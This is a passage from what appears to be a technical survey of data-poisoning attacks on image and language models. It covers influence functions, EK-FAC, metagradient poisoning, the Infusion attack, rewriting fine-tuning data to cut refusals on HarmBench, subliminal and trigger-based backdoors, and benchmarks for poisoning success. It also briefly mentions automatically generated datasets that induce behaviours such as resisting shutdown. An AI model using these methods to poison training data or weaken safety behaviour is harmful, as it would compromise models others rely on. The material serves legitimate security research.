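Removing an example corresponds to $u=-1/N$. The last term is the damping, with strength $\lambda$. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs $a$ lies above the tangent drawn at the old outputs $b$:

$$D_i(a,b)=\mathcal{L}(a,y_i)-\mathcal{L}(b,y_i)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(b,y_i)^\top(a-b)$$

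For the squared loss $\tfrac12(a-y)^2$, this works out to $\tfrac12(a-b)^2$, which doesn't depend on the label and penalizes changes to the network's own prediction. The PBRF thus describes a model that adjusts to the change in one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their original values. When $u=0$, the minimum is at $\theta^s$ by construction, so the definition works even for a network that has not converged.

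Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples from each of several MNIST networks and compared the influence estimates with three ways of computing the effect on the test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
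| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are close to noise. With 20 deletions, chance alone often produces correlations between about -0.4 and 0.4, and a random example has far less effect than the highly influential ones that Koh and Liang removed. Bae and colleagues also found no strong link between depth and the size of the gaps, contrary to Basu and colleagues.

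The high correlations in the last column mainly confirm that the straight-line approximation and the solver work well, because the PBRF was built to match the formula. They are little help in predicting the result of a victim's training. Bae and colleagues suggest that the PBRF can stand in for retraining in data poisoning, among other uses. That is plausible if the victim briefly fine-tunes a network the attacker already has, but much less so if the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker then also has to predict the warm-start gap. The reinterpretation has nonetheless caught on, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a classical answer to the original formula's poor performance.

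### How influence fades during training

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, studied the path that training takes. They first proved that the influence formula can hold even if the loss is not bowl-shaped. If the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, a small reweighting of the training data produces a new zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives its position to first order. But retraining is not guaranteed to reach that point.

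To see where retraining does go, let $d_k$ be the rate at which the parameters after $k$ steps change with the weight on example $z$. With learning rate $\eta$ and $H_k$ the Hessian of the training loss at step $k$, their result amounts to

$$d_{k+1}=(I-\eta H_k)\,d_k-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_k)$$

The second term is the example's push at this step. TracIn adds up only these pushes. The first term carries the effect of earlier pushes forward, and the curvature of the loss determines whether that effect shrinks or grows. If the loss is a bowl with constant curvature and the learning rate is small enough, $d_k$ settles at $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$, which is the influence function again. Where the curvature is negative, the effect grows at every step. Schioppa and colleagues found a curvature of about −5 in one direction of a ResNet. With a learning rate of 0.01, that curvature would multiply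 a small difference by 1.05 per step, or by about 131 over 100 steps if the curvature persisted.

In their experiments, the distance between two training runs that differed only in the weight on 16 examples did grow exponentially, even though both runs used the same batches in the same order. They then measured how long influence scores remain predictive. For 32 training examples and 16 test examples, they slightly reduced the weight of each training example, continued training, and compared the changes in test loss with the scores. For BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero and stayed there. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

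They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps but not of a full retraining. An attacker who computes one slope on a finished network therefore can't reliably predict the effect of a long training run. Koh and Liang avoided this problem by training only a top layer, whose loss is convex, and recomputing the slope after every retraining.

### Damping, Gauss–Newton and EK-FAC

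An attacker who wants to compute influence across all the layers of a network also has to make the inverse Hessian tractable. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) did so for language models with up to 52 billion parameters; earlier work had reached 300 million. The method replaces the Hessian in several stages.

Damping adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. With $\lambda=0.01$, the inverse multiplies a gradient along a direction with a curvature of 0.001 by 91 instead of 1,000, while the multiplier for a curvature of 1 only falls from 1 to 0.99. Damping makes the calculation stable, but it gives less weight to the flattest directions, which were the most useful ones in the 2017 attack.

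The Gauss–Newton approximation removes negative curvature. The loss depends on the parameters through the network's outputs, so its curvature has two sources: the loss curves as a function of the outputs, and the outputs curve as functions of the parameters. The approximation keeps only the first source. If $J_i$ is the matrix of slopes of the outputs for image $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $B_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, the Hessian becomes

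$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i^\top B_i\,J_i$$

The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so $G$ has no negative curvature and $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026), following Bae and colleagues, points out that replacing the Hessian with $G$ is an approximation for ordinary influence but exact for the PBRF. It is exact because the part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out is multiplied by the slope of the objective with respect to the outputs, and the slope of a Bregman divergence is zero at $\theta^s$.

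The matrix $G$ is still far too big to store. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) shrinks it by treating each layer separately, as if the gradients in different layers were uncorrelated. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so its part of $G$ has a trillion entries. But the gradient for a weight is the product of two numbers, the input that the weight receives and the slope of the loss at the output it feeds. K-FAC assumes that these inputs and slopes are independent, which allows it to replace the layer's part of $G$ with two small matrices. One holds the average products of pairs of inputs, and the other holds the average products of pairs of output slopes:

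$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx C_{\text{in}}\otimes C_{\text{out}}$$

The Kronecker product, written $\otimes$, multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Each small matrix has a million entries, so inverting both takes on the order of two billion operations, compared with $10^{18}$ for the full block.

The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, corrects part of the error introduced by the independence assumption. The two small matrices give a set of directions in the layer's parameter space and a curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient along that direction. It computes these gradients using labels sampled from the network's predictions, not the true labels. To multiply a vector by the inverse, a program rotates it into these directions, divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$, and rotates it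 back.

The most compute-intensive part of EK-FAC runs once per network, and every later target reuses the result. Stochastic estimation starts again for each target and often needs thousands of steps. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate and orders of magnitude faster, but they judged accuracy by agreement with the PBRF and left open how well the PBRF describes real training. They expect the estimates to miss large reorganisations inside a network during training. Their remaining bottleneck was computing a gradient for every candidate training text, which for a full search would take as much compute as training the model. This is a much smaller problem for someone poisoning a training set of 50,000 small images. Rosser and colleagues used damped EK-FAC in their 2026 attack.

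### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) avoid the inverse Hessian by differentiating through the training process. Training is a long sequence of calculations that a program can differentiate, so in principle the chain rule gives the exact slope of the final result with respect to every training pixel. They call this slope a metagradient and compute it through thousands of training steps, compared with two in MetaPoison.

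The calculation runs backwards, because a forward calculation like the one for $d_k$ above would have to track every pixel separately. Suppose that training takes $K$ plain gradient steps, and let $v_K$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective at the final parameters. With $R_k$ the training loss at step $k$, the program computes

$$v_k=(I-\eta H_k)\,v_{k+1},\qquad \text{pixel slopes}=-\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(\nabla_x\nabla_\theta R_k(\theta_k)\big)^\top v_{k+1}$$

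Each $v_k$ measures how a small shift in the parameters at step $k$ would affect the final objective. The sum combines the pixels' contributions from every step.

The obstacle is memory, because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step in reverse order, and storing all the intermediate results would take terabytes even for MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves the training state at only a few steps and recreates the others by rerunning short stretches of training. This requires training to be repeatable, with the order of the data and all other random choices fixed. If the algorithm splits each stretch into ten, a run of 1,000 steps needs roughly 30 saved states and the equivalent of four training runs, in addition to the differentiation.

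For ordinary training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful, because the slope at one point did little to predict what would happen a short distance away. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for "metasmooth" procedures. They trained a network three times, on the original images and on images moved one and two small steps in a random direction, and checked whether each parameter changed in the same direction with both steps. Wider networks scored better, as did networks that normalise values before each nonlinear function rather than after it and that scale down the final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

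They tested poisoning on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 of 40,000 training images under the attacker's control. In each round they trained a new network from random weights, computed the metagradient of its loss on separate validation images, and adjusted the poisoned images to raise this loss. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same rules. The poison also lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under an ordinary training procedure without the smoothing changes.

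This attack lowers overall accuracy rather than targeting any one image. It lets pixels take any valid value and can also change the labels, so the poison is neither invisible nor clean-label. The same gradient method could be used for a targeted attack by replacing the validation loss with the loss on the target image under the wrong label, but Engstrom and colleagues did not try this. Their experiment does show that gradients through training from scratch can guide an effective attack, and that the poison can still work with new starting weights and a new order of the data.

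### Reweighting and rewriting

Leave-one-out tests change the weight of a training example, whereas a poisoner changes its content. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in language models in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They fine-tuned four models on instruction-response pairs and used EK-FAC to find the pairs that most influenced whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then intervened on 2.5% of the data and retrained from the same base model, with the data in the same order.

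When Luo and colleagues deleted the selected pairs or doubled their weight, the effects were weak and inconsistent, often no better than with random pairs and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting the responses in the same pairs, so that they declined to answer or answered regardless, moved the model's behaviour in the intended direction. The shift was larger and lasted longer than the shift from rewriting random pairs.

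In a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, one model scored 0.841 on a safety test called HarmBench before any intervention. Deleting pairs lowered the score to between 0.806 and 0.825, whichever pairs were removed. Rewriting responses to discourage refusal lowered it to 0.631 for random pairs, and to 0.416 for the pairs that influence functions had ranked as most favourable to refusal. Selecting pairs by influence made much less difference on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, where rewriting lowered the score to 0.346 for random pairs and 0.334 for influential ones.

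The influence formula helps explain the difference, because deleting a pair removes only the gradient it already has, while rewriting it replaces that gradient with a new one. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with responses rewritten to encourage declining, the scores rose sharply, and pairs that had counted against declining now favoured it. Replacing an entire response is much more obvious than an invisible image change, but the result shows that failed deletion tests are weak evidence against using influence functions to guide data edits.

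### Why direction matters more than size

An attacker who alters pixels up to a fixed bound, as in the 2017 attack, needs only the signs of the slopes, so an estimate that is ten times too large for every pixel gives the same poison. Errors in direction do more harm, but the attack can still work with many of them. If all the slopes are the same size and the estimate gets 60% of their signs right, the 40% that are wrong cancel an equal share of the right ones, and the attack keeps 20% of its first-order effect. That is about eleven times the effect of random changes of the same size, which would typically achieve about 1.8% of the full effect on a CIFAR-10 picture with its 3,072 colour values. If fewer than half the signs are right, the attack pushes the prediction the wrong way, and the fading that Schioppa and colleagues measured makes this more likely the longer the victim model trains.

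Rosser and colleagues ran the corresponding comparison in their 2026 attack, in which the network trains for only one more epoch on the altered images. Their EK-FAC directions raised the probability of the wrong label far more than random noise with the same perturbation bound did.

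## 2026: influence functions return with Infusion

Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of their network, where the influence formula is accurate. In February 2026, Rosser and colleagues applied the same formula to small networks with every layer trained. Their method, Infusion, alters 100 training images to push the prediction for a target image towards a wrong label that the attacker chooses. On CIFAR-10 it raised the probability of the chosen label every time, and it flipped about 30% of the predictions that it could flip. It had much less effect on text models.

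### How Infusion alters a training set

The attacker starts from a trained network's parameters, $\hat\theta$, and chooses a measurement $M(\theta)$, a number that grows as the network comes closer to doing what the attacker wants. To flip a prediction, the attacker measures how strongly the network favours the wrong label for the target image. Any measurement works if software can differentiate it with respect to the parameters. An attacker who changes the goal has to recompute only one gradient, $\nabla M(\hat\theta)$.

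Next, the attacker ranks the training images with the usual influence formula, replacing the test loss with the measurement and using EK-FAC to approximate the inverse Hessian. A negative score means that giving an image more weight would lower the measurement, which the attacker wants to raise. If the target is a frog and the attacker wants the label "ship", correctly labelled frogs that resemble the target probably have the lowest scores. The attacker picks the 100 images with the most negative scores.

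The attacker then changes the pixels of the 100 images. The influence formula for a changed input gives the slope of the measurement with respect to each pixel. The attacker takes 50 small steps that raise the predicted measurement, moving any pixel value that leaves the allowed range back to the nearest limit. The altered images replace the originals but keep the same labels, and the network trains on the new set.

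Koh and Liang altered at most ten images and retrained after every step. Infusion uses the same snapshot for all 50 steps and retrains only at the end. This saves a lot of computation, but nothing corrects the estimate if the parameters change unexpectedly. Infusion also has to cause a particular wrong prediction among ten labels, whereas Koh and Liang's classifier of dogs and fish had only one possible wrong label.

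### Two thousand runs on CIFAR-10

Rosser and colleagues trained a small ResNet on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. They chose 200 test images and attacked each one ten times, once for every class, for 2,000 runs in total. In each run they altered 100 training images, 0.2% of the training set, then took the network as it was after nine epochs and trained it for the tenth on the poisoned data.

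The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 runs, by 23.2 percentage points on average. The share of runs in which it was the network's top prediction rose from 10% to 37.35%. The initial 10% follows from the design. Every test image has exactly one top class, so in 200 of the 2,000 runs the attacker was asking for a label that the network already gave. None of those 200 changed to another label. Among the other 1,800 runs, 547 flipped, which is a success rate of 30.4%. (If the clean network had misclassified some of the 200 test images, a few of those flips may even be corrections.)

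The increase varied widely around its average, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. The change in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, was more consistent, averaging 5.14 with a standard deviation of 1.80. In natural logarithms, an increase of 5.14 multiplies the odds by about 170. This raises a probability of 0.6% to just over half, but 0.1% to only about 15%, and 0.01% to less than 2%. An attack can therefore have a strong and consistent effect on the odds and still leave most predictions unchanged, because a well-trained network gives most wrong labels a tiny probability.

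Rosser and colleagues also report that the chosen class gained 25.8 points relative to the other classes, and take this as confirmation that the attack is specific. But this figure follows from the 23.2-point gain in the chosen class, so it adds no evidence. Because probabilities sum to one, the other nine classes must lose an average of 2.6 points each, and 23.2 plus 2.6 is 25.8.

Gradient matching had flipped 90% of its targets on CIFAR-10, but it altered about five times the share of images that Infusion did, used a larger ResNet and trained it from scratch. We therefore can't tell from the two success rates which method is better.

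### How visible the changes are

Infusion sets a perturbation bound of 1.0 but takes 50 steps of size 0.001. If each step moves a pixel value by at most 0.001, the total change cannot exceed 0.05, so the bound has no effect. The number and size of the steps then determine how visible the changes are.

What 0.05 means in grey levels depends on the scale of the pixel values, which Rosser and colleagues do not state. Three scales are common for CIFAR-10:

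| Scale of pixel values | Largest change after 50 steps | Stated bound of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | about 13 grey levels | 255 grey levels |
| −1 to 1 | about 6 | about 128 |
| Divided by the standard deviation of the data (about a quarter of the full range) | about 3 | about 64 |

Whichever scale applies, the changes after 50 steps stay below the 16 grey levels that Geiping and colleagues allowed in many of their tests, so it is reasonable to call the edits subtle. The stated bound alone would not guarantee subtle edits, because on a scale from 0 to 1 it would let the attacker turn any picture into any other.

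These figures assume that every step has a fixed size, as in the 2017 attack, but the paper does not specify this either. If the steps were proportional to the slopes, a steep slope could move a pixel by more than 0.001 at a time, and the table would not apply. The random-noise comparison implies that the bound limits each pixel value separately, not the total distance between the two pictures.

Unlike the 2017 changes, changes of three grey levels or more survive rounding when someone saves the picture as an ordinary file.

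### Noise, mislabelled copies and the choice of images

Random noise had almost no effect on the probability of the chosen class. If the noise filled the whole stated bound, it had this little effect despite being much larger than the changes Infusion made.

Rosser and colleagues also compared Infusion with inserting several copies of the test image under the wrong label, running both attacks on the same pairs of image and class. The copies raised the probability of the wrong label more than Infusion did. In the abstract, they describe Infusion as competitive with inserting a small number of explicit examples, which is generous given this result. Infusion's advantage is that it keeps the labels clean.

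Neither comparison shows whether the inverse Hessian helps. In these runs, the network trains on the altered images for only one epoch, so the rest of the data has little time to counteract their effect on the parameters. The plain product of gradients, as in TracIn, might work nearly as well here without EK-FAC.

The ranking does help to decide which images to alter. Rosser and colleagues compared the 100 most negative images with the 100 most positive, the 100 with the largest influence in either direction, 100 random ones and the last 100 in training order. The most negative images clearly gave the strongest attacks, and among them, more negative scores went with larger effects. This is probably because these images already strongly shift the target's prediction in the direction the attacker doesn't want. Weakening or reversing that effect changes the prediction more than altering an image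 whose gradient is close to zero. For the same reason, an outsider who controls 100 unimportant images should expect much less than 30%.

### Why only the last epoch

In the standard experiment, the network trains on clean data for nine epochs and then on poisoned data for one. An attacker who adds poisoned images to a public dataset can't arrange that, because the victim would train on them from the start. The experiment matches a situation where a developer takes a network that the attacker also has and trains it briefly on data the attacker has altered.

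Rosser and colleagues tested longer exposure by starting the retraining earlier, up to a full run of ten epochs from scratch. The effect weakened the longer the network trained on the poisoned data, even though the network saw each altered image up to ten times instead of once. They suggest that the network has more opportunity to recover, and that errors in the straight-line approximation build up. The result agrees with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence scores lose their predictive power after a limited number of steps.

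Gradient matching also computes its changes on a single trained network, yet its gradients stayed aligned with the attacker's goal when the victim trained from scratch. Infusion's gradients evidently don't stay aligned well enough. Infusion's smaller poison budget may explain part of the difference, as may the data augmentation in Geiping and colleagues' optimisation. The inverse Hessian may also contribute, because it tunes the changes to the curvature around one set of parameters that the victim's network may never reach.

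Transfer between model designs was also weak. Images altered for the ResNet sometimes affected a plain convolutional network, and vice versa. Rosser and colleagues conclude in the abstract that one poisoned dataset might compromise several independently trained models, but they call the transfer "inconsistent" in their list of limitations. They see no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive a full training run, although they suspect that the pretraining of large models is more vulnerable than people have assumed.

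### Ciphers

To see what limits the method, Rosser and colleagues tested it on a task with a known structure, the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to encrypt text with the shift given in the prompt. The attacker wanted the model to use a different shift. In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted 9. The probability of 9 rose more than that of any other wrong shift, but the model still gave 16 a high probability.

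The attack worked better with 26 letters than with 29. Earlier research had found that transformers trained on this kind of arithmetic place the letters around circles and add shifts as angles. A circle with frequency $k$ gives a candidate answer that is off by $m$ letters a score proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is here the number of letters. The correct answer, $m=0$, scores 1 on every circle, and wrong answers usually score less on most of them. But with 26 letters and $k=13$, every even $m$ also scores 1, so this circle cannot separate the right answer from one that is two or four letters away. The number 29 is prime, and no circle has such a blind spot. An attack on the 26-letter model can exploit a confusion that the network already contains.

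The measurements fit this account. With 26 letters, the attack hit its target more precisely when the difference between the two shifts was even than when it had no factor in common with 26. With 29 letters, precision was uniformly lower. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies what a model has already learned. They also cite the correlation between the model's initial loss on a wrong shift and the change the attack produced. The correlation was 0.359 for 26 letters and 0.650 for 29, which accounts for about 13% and 42% of the variation, so it only weakly supports "mainly" for the 26-letter model.

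### An 8-million-parameter language model

The last experiment used GPT-Neo-8M, a language model with about 8 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of 2.12 million short, simple stories. The attacker wanted the model to predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee". For that pair, the measure was the log-probability of "cat" minus that of "bee", summed over every position in a separate set of stories where "bee" was the correct next word.

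Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so Rosser and colleagues represented each position in a story as a set of weights over the 50,257 entries in the model's vocabulary. All the weight began on the original entry. After 30 rounds of moving weight in the direction of the slope, the entry with the most weight became the new text. This replaced about 19 word pieces per story, or 10%. In the example they show, the optimisation removed "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive", roughly the opposite of what a person would write to make a model say "cat" more often. A reader can also easily see a replaced word, unlike a small change in brightness.

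The researchers altered 100 stories and repeated the final 1,000 steps of the model's training, which covered 64,000 stories. The altered stories made up 0.16% of those 64,000 and less than 0.005% of the full dataset. Ten animals each served as the correct animal and as the chosen animal, which gave 100 runs, 90 of them with two different animals. The measurement rose in most of the 90, and the chosen animal gained significantly more probability than the eight animals that were not involved in the run. But it became more probable than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of positions.

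The text experiments used a larger model and a smaller share of poisoned data than the image experiments. The influence estimate was probably less accurate too, and choosing whole words at the end discarded part of each optimised change. The results don't show which of these differences weakened the attack most. They also provide little evidence about the models that people use, which have billions of parameters.

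### What later work adds

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Infusion. The closest work is by Luo and colleagues, who in September 2026 used EK-FAC to choose examples and then replaced whole responses. They describe the fading of Infusion under longer training as a result about transformers and language models, but Rosser and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10. Luo and colleagues' own effects lasted longer. Rewriting examples that influence functions had ranked as favourable to a behaviour often had a large effect at first, which then decayed. When they rewrote unfavourable examples, the kind that Infusion alters, the effect could emerge slowly and keep growing late in training, although not in every model. The effect of a strong enough edit can therefore last through many training steps, even if the estimate used to choose the example is local.

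Infusion's first author has since published less encouraging evidence about selecting training examples. In a July 2026 post, Rosser and Lee describe fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model on 25,000 examples and trying to remove habits such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the 10% or 25% of examples ranked most responsible by EK-FAC or other methods, then trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests.

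They also built a test with a known answer by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered this to 12.2%, while random deletion lowered it to 13.9%. A language model that read each example found nearly all the bad ones, and deleting the examples it picked lowered the rate to zero. Luo and colleagues showed that deletion is a poor test of what an edit can do, but Rosser and Lee also tried an edit. They removed the markup for bold type from every training example, and the model used bold just as often. They suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out habits the model already has, much as Infusion did with the ciphers.

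Another possible weakness of the influence formula is that it ignores the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles as training text for another. They rewarded each paraphrase according to the metagradient, the exact slope of a chosen measurement with respect to that text's weight in training. After GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on the paraphrases, the signs of the changes in a 21-by-21 block of its weights formed a working QR code.

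This succeeded when the calculation assumed Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, but failed with plain gradient steps. For a single plain step, the metagradient is the product of the two gradients, which is the crude influence estimate behind TracIn and gradient matching. EK-FAC is a better estimate than that product, so the failure does not directly apply to Infusion. But Rosser and colleagues trained their story model with Adam, and their formula has no term for it. Thrush and colleagues also found that calculating over more training steps helped. They drew the number 67 without an error only when the calculation covered all 96 steps of the other model's training, and only on the second attempt.

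### Explicit documents and hidden traits

Most attacks on language models put the unwanted behaviour into the training text in plain view. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that such attacks need a nearly constant number of poison documents however large the model, whereas Infusion weakened as the model and the dataset grew. Graf and colleagues cite Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) as showing that backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive later fine-tuning and safety training. Attacks whose text looks unrelated to its effect are more similar to Infusion. In the subliminal learning experiments of Cloud and colleagues (2025), a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, wrote lists of numbers, and another model acquired the trait by training on them. This works only if both models come from the same base model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removed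 that restriction with realistic instruction data, and its poison survived all 11 data-cleaning methods tested, even one in which another model paraphrased every example. Both methods need a model to write the poison from scratch, while Infusion edits existing data and an attacker can aim it at a single prediction.

Poisoned data that looks unrelated to its effect is also becoming easier to produce. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for ordinary-looking fine-tuning data that changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Previous work had found a few dozen such datasets. Their search, which included phantom transfer and the method of Thrush and colleagues, found 6,575, for eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown. When machine learning researchers read samples and tried to pick out a behaviour the data would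 cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a model told to answer only in German, in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts didn't contain the name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

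They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose a poison example has a task feature of size 3 and a trigger feature of size 1, and the model must output 1. With a slight penalty on large weights, the model learns a weight of 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger alone produces an output of only 0.1. Adding many clean examples with the same task, no trigger and an output of 0 forces the task's weight to zero. The trigger's weight must then rise to 1, so the trigger alone produces the full output.

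Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. After they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%. Their backdoor attack used mislabelled images with a trigger, the patch. Infusion's poison has no trigger that clean data could help the model isolate, and in the CIFAR-10 runs, more training, nearly all of it on clean images, only weakened the poison's effect.

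## 2020 to 2026: which test images can be flipped, and how success is measured

Published success rates for targeted poisoning range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers ran their tests. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues measured how much the test conditions matter and proposed a common benchmark. Later work found that success also depends heavily on the target image. Under identical conditions, some images flip in every attempt and others rarely do.

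### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues first rebuilt the original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope as closely as they could. The earlier papers had used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, mostly with hand-picked classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials with random classes and targets, and then changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
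|---|---|---|
| As in the original test | 92% | 88% |
| Earlier training used random crops and flips, and plain gradient steps instead of Adam | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Feature extractor trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |

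The last row matters for attacks on real objects, whose pictures vary: mirroring the target was enough to defeat most of the attacks.

Stating the poison budget as a percentage does not make two tests comparable either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26% while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%, which reversed the ranking of the two attacks.

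### A common benchmark

The benchmark fixes the conditions that varied across earlier papers. No pixel may change by more than 8 grey levels. A repeatable random procedure picks the target images and the images to alter, so all attacks are tested on the same cases, and most scores are averages over 100 cases. When the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 images. When the victim uses a frozen feature extractor, which was trained on a separate dataset, the attacker may alter 25 of 2,500 images.

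The attacker normally designs the poison images on a ResNet-18. The victims that train from scratch are a new ResNet-18 and networks of two other designs. In the table, the gradient matching scores are those that Geiping and colleagues reported for their own attack, and the others come from Schwarzschild and colleagues:

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
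| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one proxy model | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four proxy models | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Gradient matching, two proxy models of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The scores in the first three rows are hardly different from no effect. A clean network that misclassifies 6% of test images, with the errors spread over nine wrong labels, would give a random target the label the attacker wants in about 0.7% of cases.

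Gradient matching clearly works, but its success rate is half the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported for the same network and budget with a bound of 16. It also transfers poorly to VGG11 unless the attacker includes VGG11 among the proxies. Adding more proxies of the same design did not improve transfer to VGG11.

Some results still disagree despite the benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a 25% success rate for gradient matching on MobileNetV2, while Geiping and colleagues reported 36%. Han and colleagues, who followed the benchmark's protocol in 2026, found that gradient matching flipped 75% of targets on a ResNet-18 at the same bound of 8. Their 20 trials give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance alone probably does not explain a gap of 30 points.

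The ranking of attacks also changes with the setting. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had a copy of the frozen feature extractor, but 8.5% of the time when the extractor was unfamiliar. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and somewhat larger pictures, it flipped 44% of targets in networks trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching. Each of those two figures comes from only 25 trials, which is too few to establish which attack is better.

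A budget of 1% of the training set, or a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class, may be more than a real attacker could control. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. One source supplied 14 of the dog pictures, but no source supplied more than 9 for any other class.

### What an average of 79% hides

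In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues looked at individual targets instead of averages. They took the first 100 plane images in the CIFAR-10 test set and used gradient matching to push each one towards each of the nine wrong labels. For each of the 900 image-label pairs, they trained eight victim networks from different random weights.

The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the pairs succeeded with all eight victims, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

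With only eight trials per pair, some of this spread is luck, but luck cannot account for most of it. If every pair had the same 78.94% chance of success, about 15% of pairs would succeed in all eight trials, and only about 1% would succeed in three or fewer. Part of the remaining variation may come from the poison images, since one optimisation run can turn out better than another. The rest comes from differences between targets and between wrong labels.

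### Three ways to predict difficulty without attacking

Xu and colleagues propose three measures that a defender can calculate without making any poison images.

Xu and colleagues call the first measure ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They train 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and check after every epoch whether the network classifies the test image correctly. EPA is the share of these 4,000 checks in which the network is right. An image that every network learns early and never gets wrong again has an EPA near 1. If networks learn an image late, or keep switching between right and wrong classifications, its EPA is lower, and Xu and colleagues expect it to be easier to poison.

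EPA gives one number per image and ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. The poisoning distance takes the label into account. It is the smallest single gradient step that makes a trained network give the target the wrong label:

$$\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{parameters } \hat\theta-\eta\,g_{\text{adv}} \text{ give } x_t \text{ the label } y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

Here $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss, as in gradient matching. In the two-point regression example, the fitted parameter is 0.0263 and this gradient is 1.026, so any step size larger than 0.0256 flips the prediction. Strictly, the measure is a step size, not a distance, because the same step size moves the parameters further when the gradient is larger. For a deep network, a binary search finds the smallest step size that flips the prediction.

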